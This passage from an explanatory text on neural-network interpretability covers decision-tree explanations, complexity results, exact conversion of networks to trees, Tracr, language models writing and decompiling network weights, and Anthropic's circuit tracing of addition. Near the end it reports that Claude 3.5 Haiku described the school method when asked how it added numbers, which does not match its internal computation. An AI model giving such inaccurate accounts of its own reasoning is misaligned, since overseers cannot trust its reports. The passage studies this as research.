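Any applicant could follow the tree's trace, but the network's trace makes sense only to someone who knows what h1 and h2 do. h1 counts the good factors after the first, and h2 counts those after the second. Subtracting h2 stops a third good factor from raising the output above 1. The designer knows this, but the run doesn't record it. The values are also partly arbitrary. If training had produced h1 = max(0, 0.37s − 0.37) and an output weight of 1/0.37 to compensate, the trace would show 0.37 for h1 where it now shows 1, and every decision would be the same.

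In one respect, though, the network's trace is closer to the bank's policy. The bank treats the three factors alike, and so does the network, since h1 and h2 have the same values for all three applicants with exactly two good factors. The tree has to test the factors in some order, and a reader might think that income comes first because it matters most. As with MYCIN's rules, the tree's trace doesn't show whether there is a reason for the order. No part of the tree corresponds to "at least two" either, so a reader would have to compare all six leaves to discover it.

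### Which inputs settled the decision?

The tree tested all three factors for the applicant (1, 0, 1), but good income and history were enough for approval, whatever the collateral was worth. The trace correctly includes the collateral test but doesn't show that its result made no difference to the decision.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call a set of input values a "sufficient reason" for a decision if those values fix the decision whatever the other inputs are. They imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and type smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason if they guarantee rejection regardless of the paper's content.

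For our applicant, good income and good history are a sufficient reason for approval, because the bank approves both (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). This reason is also irreducible, meaning neither value can be dropped. For example, good history alone would also cover (0, 0, 1), which the bank refuses. A decision may have several irreducible reasons. An applicant with three good factors has three, one for each pair of factors.

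Sufficient reasons depend only on which inputs lead to which decisions, so the tree and the network have exactly the same ones. Neither trace lists them. The network adds up all three inputs every time, and the tree makes an unnecessary test on four of its six paths. Changing the order of the tests wouldn't fix this. Whichever factor comes first, if it is good and the second is bad, the tree must test the third. If the third is good, the test of the second was unnecessary.

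Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that a path in a decision tree can contain as many unnecessary tests as the number of inputs allows. Suppose a rule approves anyone with at least one good factor out of m. Any correct tree must have a path on which the first m − 1 tests come out bad and the last comes out good. The path lists m results, but the last one alone is a sufficient reason for approval.

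They also found such paths in real trees, including many from textbooks. In published examples from software designed to find the best small, readable tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained at least one unnecessary test. One path tested five inputs when two were enough. In some trees trained on more complex data, the unnecessary inputs on a path outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one. These results weaken the common assumption that a decision tree is its own best explanation, although the unnecessary tests are easy to remove.

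One way to remove them is to compare the path with every path that leads to a different decision, and to note where the two conflict. For (1, 0, 1), there are three refusing paths:

- Income good, collateral bad, history bad: conflicts on history.
- Income bad, collateral bad: conflicts on income.
- Income bad, collateral good, history bad: conflicts on all three.

A sufficient reason must conflict with every refusing path, since otherwise an applicant could match the reason and still be refused. The first two paths require the reason to include history and income. These also conflict with the third path, so the reason can omit collateral. The same method works for inputs such as age, where the reason can give the whole range on the path ("25 or under") instead of the applicant's exact age. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the tree and was negligible in the experiments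 of Izza and colleagues.

### How hard is it to find a reason?

Finding an irreducible reason in a tree is easy, but finding the smallest one can be much harder. If a bank approved anyone with good income, or with both good collateral and good history, an applicant with all three would have two irreducible reasons: income alone, or collateral and history together. An algorithm that drops unnecessary factors one by one might end up with either. With hundreds of inputs, there could be an enormous number of candidate reasons.

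Computer scientists sort problems like this by how the work grows with the size of the input:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Whether a large sudoku has a solution is one, because a filled-in grid is quick to check, even if it is slow to find.
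- coNP is the mirror image, in which every "no" has a quick proof, such as a counterexample.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems in which even checking a proposed answer may mean solving a coNP problem.
- #P contains problems that ask how many solutions there are.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in it. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

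Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard several questions about explanations are to answer computationally for three types of system with yes-or-no inputs. The first is a decision diagram, which is like a tree except that branches can merge. The second is a perceptron, which compares a single weighted sum with a cut-off. The third is a multilayer network, which has hidden units like h1 and h2.

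| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| With these inputs fixed, how many cases does it approve? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

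A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never merge, so the problems that can be solved quickly for diagrams can also be solved quickly for trees. As with diagrams, no known method quickly finds the shortest explanation for a tree in every case, even though trees are the classic example of a readable model.

The first row is the easiest to see. In a tree, a proposed reason is sufficient if all the remaining leaves agree after we fix the values it names and delete the branches that contradict them. In a perceptron, it is sufficient if the total still passes the cut-off when every other input has its least favourable value. A perceptron can implement the lending rule by approving when s reaches 2. Good income and history bring s to 2 even with collateral at its worst, so together they are sufficient.

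No such shortcut works for every multilayer network, because a network can contain any logical formula. The unit max(0, x + y − 1) from the XOR network computes "and", max(0, 1 − x) computes "not", and these two are enough to build any formula. An empty set of inputs is a sufficient reason for the network's answer exactly when the formula gives the same answer for every possible input, and checking this is a standard coNP-complete problem.

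*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to statements such as "you would have got the loan even if your collateral had been bad". These statements are also easier to compute for decision diagrams and perceptrons than for multilayer networks.

The results support the common view that trees are easier to explain than networks, but they measure the work of explanation relative to the system's size, and a tree may be far larger than a network that makes the same decisions. Suppose the bank looked at 100 factors and approved anyone with at least 51 good ones. The network would need only two hidden units, max(0, s − 50) and max(0, s − 51). A decision diagram that kept count of the good and bad results would need 2,550 tests. A tree can't merge branches with the same count, so it would have about 2 × 10²⁹ leaves, too many to store. More generally, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) show in *Oblique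 Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M hidden units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, if the tree may test weighted sums of the inputs.

Barceló and colleagues also warn that their analysis covers only the worst case, and they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. A result such as "coNP-complete" means that probably no method is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy. In the 100-factor network, for example, anyone who has understood the two hidden units can see immediately that any 51 of the good factors form a smallest sufficient reason for an approval.

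### What will it do on every input?

A sufficient reason covers every applicant who shares certain values. The bank might also want guarantees about all applicants, for example that the system never approves anyone with no good factors. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether such a guarantee holds. His theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program outputs and not how it is written.

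Kleene's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose a checker always finished and correctly reported whether a program ever approves an applicant with no good factors. We could then write a program E that obtains its own code and runs the checker on it. If the checker reports that E never approves such applicants, E approves everybody. If it reports that E sometimes does, E follows the lending tree, which never approves them. Either way, the report is wrong, so no such checker can exist. The same proof works for any other property of this type if we replace the two behaviours with one that has the property and one that lacks it.

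Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and the three-line lending program is easy to check. The theorem also doesn't apply to finite trees or to feedforward networks, in which values pass from input to output without loops. Both always finish after a fixed number of steps and can't run a checker on themselves as E does. If their inputs are yes-or-no values, one can in principle try every combination. The lending rule has only eight combinations, so one can check either version completely by hand in a few minutes, even if checking is hard in the worst case.

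This stops being practical as the number of inputs grows. The 100-factor rule has 2¹⁰⁰ possible applicants, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Checking a network with that many inputs requires a method that covers many applicants at once.

### Rewriting a network as a list of cases

One way is to split the inputs according to which hidden units are on. A unit is off when it outputs 0, and on when it passes its total along. If we know which units are on, the "max" disappears from every formula and the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum. With n hidden units there are at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, so the network is equivalent to a list of at most 2ⁿ cases. The lending network has two hidden units and therefore four patterns:

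- Both off, when s is at most 1: the output is 0.
- h1 on and h2 off, when s is above 1 and at most 2: the output is s − 1.
- Both on, when s is above 2: the output is (s − 1) − (s − 2) = 1.
- h1 off and h2 on: impossible, since s can't be both at most 1 and above 2.

The three possible cases reproduce the network's output exactly, even for inputs between 0 and 1 that the bank never uses. They also make it possible to check the 100-factor network without testing every combination of inputs, which would take 40 trillion years. That network has the same three cases, with 50 and 51 in place of 1 and 2, so its output is 0 up to s = 50 and 1 from s = 51 onward.

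Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, describes the procedure for networks with several layers. Once we know which units in the first layer are on, we can write the input to each second-layer unit as a weighted sum of the original inputs, and the unit is on if that sum is positive. Repeating this for each layer produces a decision tree in which every path tests each hidden unit once. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof that every feedforward network with "max(0, …)" units has an exactly equivalent tree of this type.

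In one of Aytekin's examples, a network with four hidden units had learned to approximate y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, but many were unreachable, for instance because they required x to be both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Removing these left five cases, each a straight line over part of the range. Some properties of the network were easier to see in these cases than in its weights. The cases were not symmetrical around zero, so the network had not learned the symmetry of the curve. For every x above 1, it computed 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 4.1 at x = 2, close to the correct 4. At x = 5, well outside the training range, the same line gives about 14.5, while the correct value is 25.

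Larger networks can have far too many cases to list. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 units already gives up to 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. How many of these are possible depends partly on the number of inputs. With three inputs, each unit switches from off to on at a flat plane in three-dimensional space, and 64 planes can divide that space into at most 43,745 regions. With 64 or more inputs, as in almost any image classifier, all 2⁶⁴ branches may be possible.

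The method is also exact only for units whose output is made of straight pieces. A unit whose output follows a smooth curve would need infinitely many cases, so a finite tree can only approximate it. Most large language models use smooth functions, so the conversion would not be exact for them even if the number of cases were manageable.

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of cases by building only the branches that the training data reach. They tested the method on three small datasets, including one about irises and one about cars, and the trees matched the networks' outputs to within rounding error. They project that for a network with 10,000 hidden units, an earlier method that builds the full tree would take about 10⁴⁹ years, while theirs would take between 3 and 30 minutes and use between 31 and 630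 gigabytes of memory.

The figures for 10,000 units are extrapolations from smaller networks. Monke and colleagues used a computer with 96 gigabytes of memory, and by their growth rates it would run out at roughly 3,500 hidden units on the most demanding dataset. They expect further difficulties with images. So in late 2025, exact conversion was realistic for networks with simple inputs and perhaps a few thousand hidden units, and only for part of their behaviour. If a new applicant produces an on/off pattern that never occurred in the training data, the tree has no branch for that person until somebody adds one, so it can't be used to predict what the network will do on every input.

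Programs that test a single property can avoid listing all the cases, because one counterexample refutes the property. Researchers can also settle for a weaker guarantee. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies sufficient reasons to systems that combine a neural network with a symbolic program, and describes a version that only has to hold for inputs within a chosen distance of the original. This weaker version is easier to check, partly because many units stay on or stay off throughout such a small region. But it would not justify telling an applicant that the other factors could not have mattered.

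Even when a network can be converted into a tree, the tree may be hard to read. The lending tree tests one named factor at a time, whereas a tree converted from a network tests weighted sums that may involve every input, such as whether 0.8 × income − 1.3 × collateral + 0.4 × history is above 0.2. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand, and use them instead to calculate how much each input contributed to the output. Another approach is to train networks with few non-zero weights, so that each unit depends on only a few others.

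## Neural networks written as programs and read back as code

Converting a trained network into a decision tree gives an exact description, but often one that nobody can read. One way around this is to write a readable program first and then translate it into weights, so that the program describes the network exactly. Researchers have had software for this since 2023. In autumn 2026 they reported that a language model could do this from a description of the task, and that language models could also translate such weights back into code.

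### Compiling a program into weights

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, characters or other symbols) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Two kinds of layer update these lists. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of the numbers at other positions, which moves information along the sequence. A feedforward layer updates each position's list separately.

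RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Its operations correspond to a transformer's layers. For each position in a sequence, "select" chooses a set of positions, and "aggregate" averages a value over them. Other operations change the value at each position independently. In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner and colleagues introduced a compiler that translates RASP code into the weights of a transformer.

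For example, this RASP program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
previous = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(previous, is_x)
```

For the sequence "x a x", it computes the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

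Tracr turns each line into a part of the network. The first becomes a lookup table in a feedforward layer, which gives 1 for x and 0 for any other token. The second sets the scores in an attention layer, where each position's share of the average is proportional to e raised to its score. If the weights produce a score of 100 for every selected position and 0 for the rest, an unselected position's share is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times that of a selected one, which is effectively zero. The averaging in the same layer carries out the third line. Tracr also gives each variable its own units, so "is_x" has a fixed place in the network that no other variable uses.

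*Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that Tracr can represent any function with finitely many possible inputs exactly, as a lookup table, but only approximates continuous functions, to a chosen accuracy. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the networks Tracr produces often have more layers than they need and keep many more numbers per position than trained transformers do.

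Tracr's developers wanted networks with known workings on which to test interpretability tools, and did not expect anyone to compile a full language model this way. But the compiler shows that a transformer can look like any other long list of weights and still have an exact description three lines long. Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models does not account for such shorter equivalents.

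### A language model that writes weights

On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Weight-space programming is their name for having a general-purpose language model read or write a neural network's weights directly, without training the network. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises the post's eight experiments, in which Astra identified what trained networks did, repaired faulty ones and wrote new ones.

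In one experiment, Astra was asked for networks that play small versions of three video games, including Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the board to bounce a ball against bricks. The board is a 10 by 10 grid, and each cell has six inputs that show which kinds of object it contains. The 600 inputs feed two layers of 32 units, followed by six outputs, one per action. The network has 20,486 weights, including the constants. Astra received the rules and source code of the game and had to give all the weights in one reply, without running any code or testing the network.

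Astra's network scored 517, while a network of the same shape that Takehi and colleagues trained by trial and error for 500 million steps scored 25. That comparison probably makes Astra look better than it should, because other researchers have reported a score of about 679 on this game after tuning the same training method.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute in London, described in the working note *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra wrote three new Breakout networks for them, which scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra was not recalling a network from its training data, they also asked for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, neither of which exists elsewhere. The networks for these versions averaged 515, while a network that Astra had written for the ordinary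 game scored 0.5 and 0 on them.

Goworek and colleagues also asked several language models to write the same strategy in Python. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, wrote a program that scored 580, but the network it wrote scored only 31. Astra's program scored 696 and its networks averaged 457. Models could write a good strategy as code before they could write it as weights, which suggests that the new ability is translating code into weights. Astra seems to do this without the fixed rules that Tracr follows.

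This doesn't make networks a better way to express such strategies, because programs scored higher in these tests and *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found that written networks took no less computation per step. Some were also very fragile. The study tested 18 networks whose layout and weights had both been chosen by the language models. When the weights were changed by about one part in ten million, five of them succeeded less than half as often, although five others withstood changes a thousand times as large.

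### Reading the Breakout network back

Astra's Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights and uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these units track the ball's direction, and the other four predict the column where it will land, accounting for bounces off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network has no connections from the inputs that represent the bricks, because a player who always returns the ball will hit them eventually.

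Goworek and colleagues asked two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate this network into Python. Translating weights back into a readable program is called decompiling. Each model worked separately and received the weights, the network's layout, and the game's rules and code. The models could use Python to analyse the weights, but their instructions forbade them to run the network, or any layer of it, on an input. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus 5.5 in about six.

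Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, both also had the same average score as the network, 502.9. In a second test, neither model received any information about the game, but their programs still reproduced the network's outputs. Opus 5.5 also correctly guessed that the inputs represented a ball, its trail and a paddle.

The method also worked on bad networks. The two models decompiled Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 336, 14 and 1. The programs matched the networks' behavior, including their mistakes, in every state tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not write a strong Breakout network, also decompiled Astra's network without an error.

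These results come from a small number of runs. The ban on running the network was enforced only by instruction, although another language model later checked the records and found no violations. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra also wrote most of the experiment's code, and nobody has reviewed it independently.

### Why large weights give exact rules

The programs for Astra's network matched it even on impossible boards, such as one with two balls. The programs for Opus 5.5's network were exact only on boards that can occur in a game. The difference comes from the size of the decision units' weights, which were between 200 and 1,000 in Astra's network and 3 or −3 in Opus 5.5's.

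For example, suppose a simplified unit should switch on when there is a ball in a certain part of the board. It counts the balls there, n, and computes the total w(n − ½), where w is its weight. It then applies an S-shaped curve that turns large negative totals into 0, large positive totals into 1, and totals in between into intermediate values.

| Balls in that part | Output if w = 3 | Output if w = 1,000 |
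|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1 |

A real game has one ball, so the unit with the small weight outputs only 0.18 or 0.82. A rule with two cases, "ball here" and "no ball here", describes it exactly. On a board with two balls it outputs 0.99, which the rule doesn't cover. Later units add up such values, and the extra 0.17 might change the chosen action. With the large weight, two balls produce the same output as one, so the two-case rule stays exact on every board.

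The 600 inputs allow about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ different boards, far too many to test, so an exact match on all of them has to be proved from how the units work. That is much easier when the units are always fully on or fully off.

### How close this comes to self-explanation

In the reply that contained the weights, Astra also described what each part of the network was for. Two readers, one of them a model from a different company, later reconstructed the same account from the weights. This example comes closer to an exact self-explanation of a neural network than any earlier one in this area.

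This isn't quite self-explanation, because the Breakout network can only choose actions and produced none of these accounts. Astra explained a separate system it had built. If Astra and the network are treated as a single system, the explanation covers only the network, which is the simpler part. Astra's reasoning while it designed the network is hidden, and its design notes do not show how it arrived at this plan or these numbers.

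There was also no guarantee that the notes matched the weights. Swartout's XPLAIN generated code from the recorded facts and principles, so the record could not describe a different program. Astra wrote its description first and then the weights. If it made a mistake in between, the description would match what Astra intended but not the network it made. Opus 4.5 wrote a Breakout network that scored 1, presumably not what it intended. The program decompiled from that network included its mistakes, which a description of the intended strategy would have left out.

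Readers can therefore rely on Astra's description mainly because somebody checked it against the weights. The Python programs are more precise, since their outputs are exact on all the states tested, whereas the description gives only the role of each unit.

### Tasks with and without a short program

A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but many tasks people use neural networks for have no known short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for one of these tasks, recognising handwritten digits, under the same conditions. Astra designed a first layer that detected strokes, closed loops and ink in certain regions, and a second layer that compared the results with several hand-drawn versions of each digit.

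The three networks Astra wrote recognised 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test images, an average of about 50%. Guessing would give about 10%. A network of the same shape reached 96.7% after training on 60,000 images, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%. Astra's networks did well on 0s and 1s but recognised only about a fifth of the 9s. Astra could evidently turn a vague idea of what digits look like into working weights, but that idea was much less accurate than what a network learns from examples.

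Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, found a similar divide on a wider range of tasks. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write small transformers by setting the weights in code, and it was not allowed to train them. It saw the resulting accuracy and revised the weights 30 to 50 times. On 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as multiplication and sorting, all 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples each.

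One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, A and B, by repeatedly replacing them with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 12 and 8, this gives (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and then (4, 0), where it stays, so the answer is 4. Three units are enough for each step. They compute max(0, A − B), max(0, B − A) and A. The first two add up to |A − B|, and subtracting the first from the third gives the smaller number.

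The network repeats this block 1,000 times, which is enough for any pair of numbers with up to three digits. The slowest pair, 999 and 1, needs all 1,000 steps. Given 5,000 and 1, the network would run out of steps and give the wrong answer. So the description "it computes the greatest common divisor" is exact for the tested inputs but false beyond them.

Opus 5.5's networks did less well on tasks involving ordinary language. On three of four tasks, they did clearly better than always giving the most common answer. They failed on the fourth, which was to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best network for judging whether a film review is positive used 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive evidence after a word such as "not". A person can read all this, but it is a crude account of how language expresses opinions.

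Mehta and colleagues then tested whether a short description captured each network. Opus 5.5 described the network in at most 200 words, and a new session of the same model had to rebuild it from that text alone. On the 13 algorithmic tasks, all the rebuilt networks were again 100% accurate. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks were on average only 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals, but the two often made different predictions on individual examples, with a correlation of 0.74 between their predictions.

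### Reading networks that training produced

Trained networks look very different from written ones. The trained Breakout network has almost no zero weights. Its typical weight is about 0.08, and none is as large as 9. Astra set only 4% of the weights in its network, and the typical weight it set was 10.

Even so, when Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks, each trained on a different game, both models named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the models did no better than chance. But most of the information they needed was in the first layer. If a kind of object never appears in a cell, training hardly changes the weights for that object in that cell, so the first layer is roughly a map of where objects were during training. A few lines of code can turn it into a picture in which a person can see Breakout's paddle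 along the bottom row.

To test whether Astra could read more than this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games. In one, a version of Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player hits them by walking to a hole and choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra named the game in all three attempts and found the nine holes, having found six in an earlier network that used only six. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the action that hits them.

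In the second game, a falling asteroid has to dodge shots from a spaceship. Astra described the movements almost exactly, but never identified the ship as the source of the shots and called the game Frogger. In the third, the "up" and "down" actions fire at targets above and below the player. In one attempt out of three, Astra inferred this from the player never leaving the middle row even though both actions had strong weights. Overall, Astra identified where things were but mostly missed what the actions did.

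Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a sharper division with image classifiers. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools, the weights of networks with about 125,000 parameters. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of small images in ten categories. Its output weights fall into two groups, for vehicles and animals, and Opus 5.5 correctly named the dataset and all ten categories.

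Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which left the network just as accurate but moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 found the group at its new position from the weights, but it named the outputs from memory, using the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of categories and got all nine wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. In another test, it mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier, and decided that an output for trees stood for frogs.

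Some of Opus 5.5's deductions were impressive. For example, it inferred from a running average that one network had stopped training after about three steps. Each step multiplies the average's initial value by 0.9, and the values it saw were close to 0.9³ = 0.729. But most of Ahmed's tests were single runs with one model, and few readers of any kind could follow 125,000 weights without a calculator. The results therefore do not establish a limit on what can be learned from weights.

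Kundu's replication also used Opus 5.5, with three small language models that had learned one each of Python code, English, and Japanese in Latin letters. Opus 5.5 could analyse their weights with Python, and in all 15 runs the parts it identified included the one that copies earlier text. When asked which language the model had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 runs. As in Ahmed's tests, it could find a mechanism but only made a likely guess about what it was for.

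Larger networks are also harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra, working without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

### Repairing a network without a full explanation

The best-known claim in the MIT post is about Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra, which could use Python and run the model a limited number of times, traced the repetition to one pattern of activity produced by two layers. Astra removed that pattern by editing 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

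When Kundu gave Opus 5.5 the same task, it raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% by changing only the last stage of the model, without touching that pattern. One change made the choice of words more random, which alone brought the score to about 21%. Others changed how likely the model was to write "Wait" or to stop thinking and answer. Two quite different edits fixed the same fault, so a successful repair doesn't confirm the explanation that led to it.

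Critics replied to the post within days. As Goworek and colleagues report, Matthew Honnibal pointed out that only three of its eight experiments used raw weights alone, and that the work on language models relied on Python. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called the paper "cool" but thought Astra was doing an established kind of interpretability research surprisingly well. Neither objection affects the experiment that decompiled the Breakout network, although its two readers could also use Python.

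### Why one pass is not enough

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) studied much smaller networks and found a possible reason why language models lose track between the first and last layers. It trained a language model with about 3 billion parameters to predict the output of transformers with only about 2,000. Every training step used a new small transformer, so the language model had to learn the calculation instead of memorising the answers.

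The model first learned to compute weighted sums. Its accuracy stayed at about 10%, the chance level, for the first 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. But when the researchers had it compute a whole feedforward layer at once, its accuracy plateaued at 45%.

This happened because the language model had learned to copy the feedforward layer's input and had never learned to use the layer's weights. In a transformer, a feedforward layer adds its result to its input, so the output is h + f(h), where h is the input and f is the calculation with the weights. Using h alone is enough to predict the right class 45.1% of the time.

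Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into five passes, one for each multiplication by a table of weights. Ordinary code did the remaining steps, including the non-linear ones, and supplied each intermediate result to the next pass. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. The language model could read the weights but could not chain the operations within a single pass.

The language model and the code achieved the 99% together, and the code did the part that the language model had failed to do. They also only predicted the small transformers' outputs and didn't describe a strategy. The transformers had learned random assignments of tokens to classes, so there was no strategy to find.

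### Recovering programs from trained transformers

Researchers first decompiled networks whose programs they already knew. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), for example, they generated random RASP programs, compiled them into transformers, and used the pairs to train a model that translates weights into code. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried to decompile transformers that had learned a task through ordinary training, which is harder. This paper has been peer reviewed for a major machine-learning conference, unlike the November preprints on weight-space programming.

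Their method first translates a transformer exactly into a program in a version of RASP. They proved that such a program exists for a common type of transformer, provided that fixed multiplications can replace its normalisation steps. These steps rescale the numbers at each position by an amount that depends on the input, and in many trained networks a fixed amount works almost as well. But the program needs separate lines for every path that information can take through the layers, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The translation of a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines.

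Software then removed every part that barely affected the network's answers and tried to replace the remaining tables of weights with simple named operations. For the task of finding the most frequent character, this left three lines, which average the tokens to find each character's share and choose the largest. The software reduced the 56-line program for a one-layer network to an equivalent program of three lines.

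Another program checks brackets that may be nested up to four deep. At each point, it must say whether an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string may come next. Attention can compute averages but not counts, so the program works with shares. The string begins with a start marker, which occurs exactly once, and its share therefore tells the program how much one token is worth. An opening bracket is allowed if

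share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of the start marker.

After "((()", there are five tokens including the marker, so the shares are 3/5 for opening brackets, 1/5 for closing brackets and 1/5 for the marker. The difference between the opening and closing shares is 2/5, which is less than 4/5, so another opening bracket is allowed. The network learned this method in training, without anyone designing it.

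Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's output at every position on at least 90% of the inputs. Among tasks where the network also worked on inputs longer than those in training, they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 tasks involving simple formal languages. They failed on all six tasks where the network did not work on longer inputs. Such networks may rely on a collection of special cases that no short program can express.

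The researchers could therefore choose between an exact program that nobody could read and a short, readable one that might be wrong on up to a tenth of the inputs. The short program is an approximate explanation by this standard, even when it describes the correct algorithm. The networks were also small, with at most four layers, and each performed a single task.

Another option is to train a network in a way that makes it easier to read. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes work by Friedman and colleagues, who restricted a transformer during training so that they could later convert it into a program. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried a looser restriction on a language model. They trained a weight-sparse transformer, in which each unit has only a few non-zero weights, hoping it would represent each concept in one place.

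Limiting the model to few connections makes it much less capable. According to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, Leo Gao, one of the researchers, estimated that it was at most as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI developed in 2018, although nobody had compared the two directly. Having few connections makes the parts easier to trace, but it doesn't make an explanation exact. A researcher who explains only the connections behind one behaviour still has to check that the rest don't affect it.

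### What made exact reading possible

Astra's Breakout network had few non-zero weights, its units were either fully on or fully off, and a short program could perform its task. None of these studies varied these three properties separately, but comparing their results gives some idea of what each contributed.

Having a short program for the task seems to have mattered most in decompiling networks. Huang and colleagues recovered three-line programs from ordinary trained transformers, which had neither sparse weights nor on/off units. But the network must also have learned the short program. They found that a network's layout, random starting weights and length of training all affected whether it worked on longer inputs, and therefore whether they could decompile it.

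Sparsity made the program easier to find. A reader of the Breakout network had to understand 6 units in the first layer. In one of Ahmed's tests, the last hidden layer alone had 78 units, and Opus 5.5 reported tracing rough effects through only 10 to 18 of them. On/off units extended the exact match to boards that never occur, but they weren't needed for an exact match during play, since the programs for Opus 5.5's network were exact there too.

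Large language models as a whole have none of these advantages. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that one could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are too varied, but they think it might contain small programs for particular tasks. One program they recovered copies text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what came after it. The text-copying parts of real language models work the same way.

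## How a language model adds, and how it says it adds

Addition is a good place to look for a small program inside a large language model, because everyone agrees on the right answer and most adults know a method for finding it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers that examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, works out 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to many tasks and compares its findings on addition with the model's own explanation.

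The model gave the right answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached that answer, it described the method that schools teach, which doesn't match the computation they found inside it. The researchers' own account is also approximate, but unlike the model's, it is based on measurements, so others can check where it is inaccurate.

### Rough size and last digit

The researchers describe the model's work in terms of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as a number ending in 6, or that makes a particular output more likely. When the model added 36 and 59, the features formed several parallel paths.

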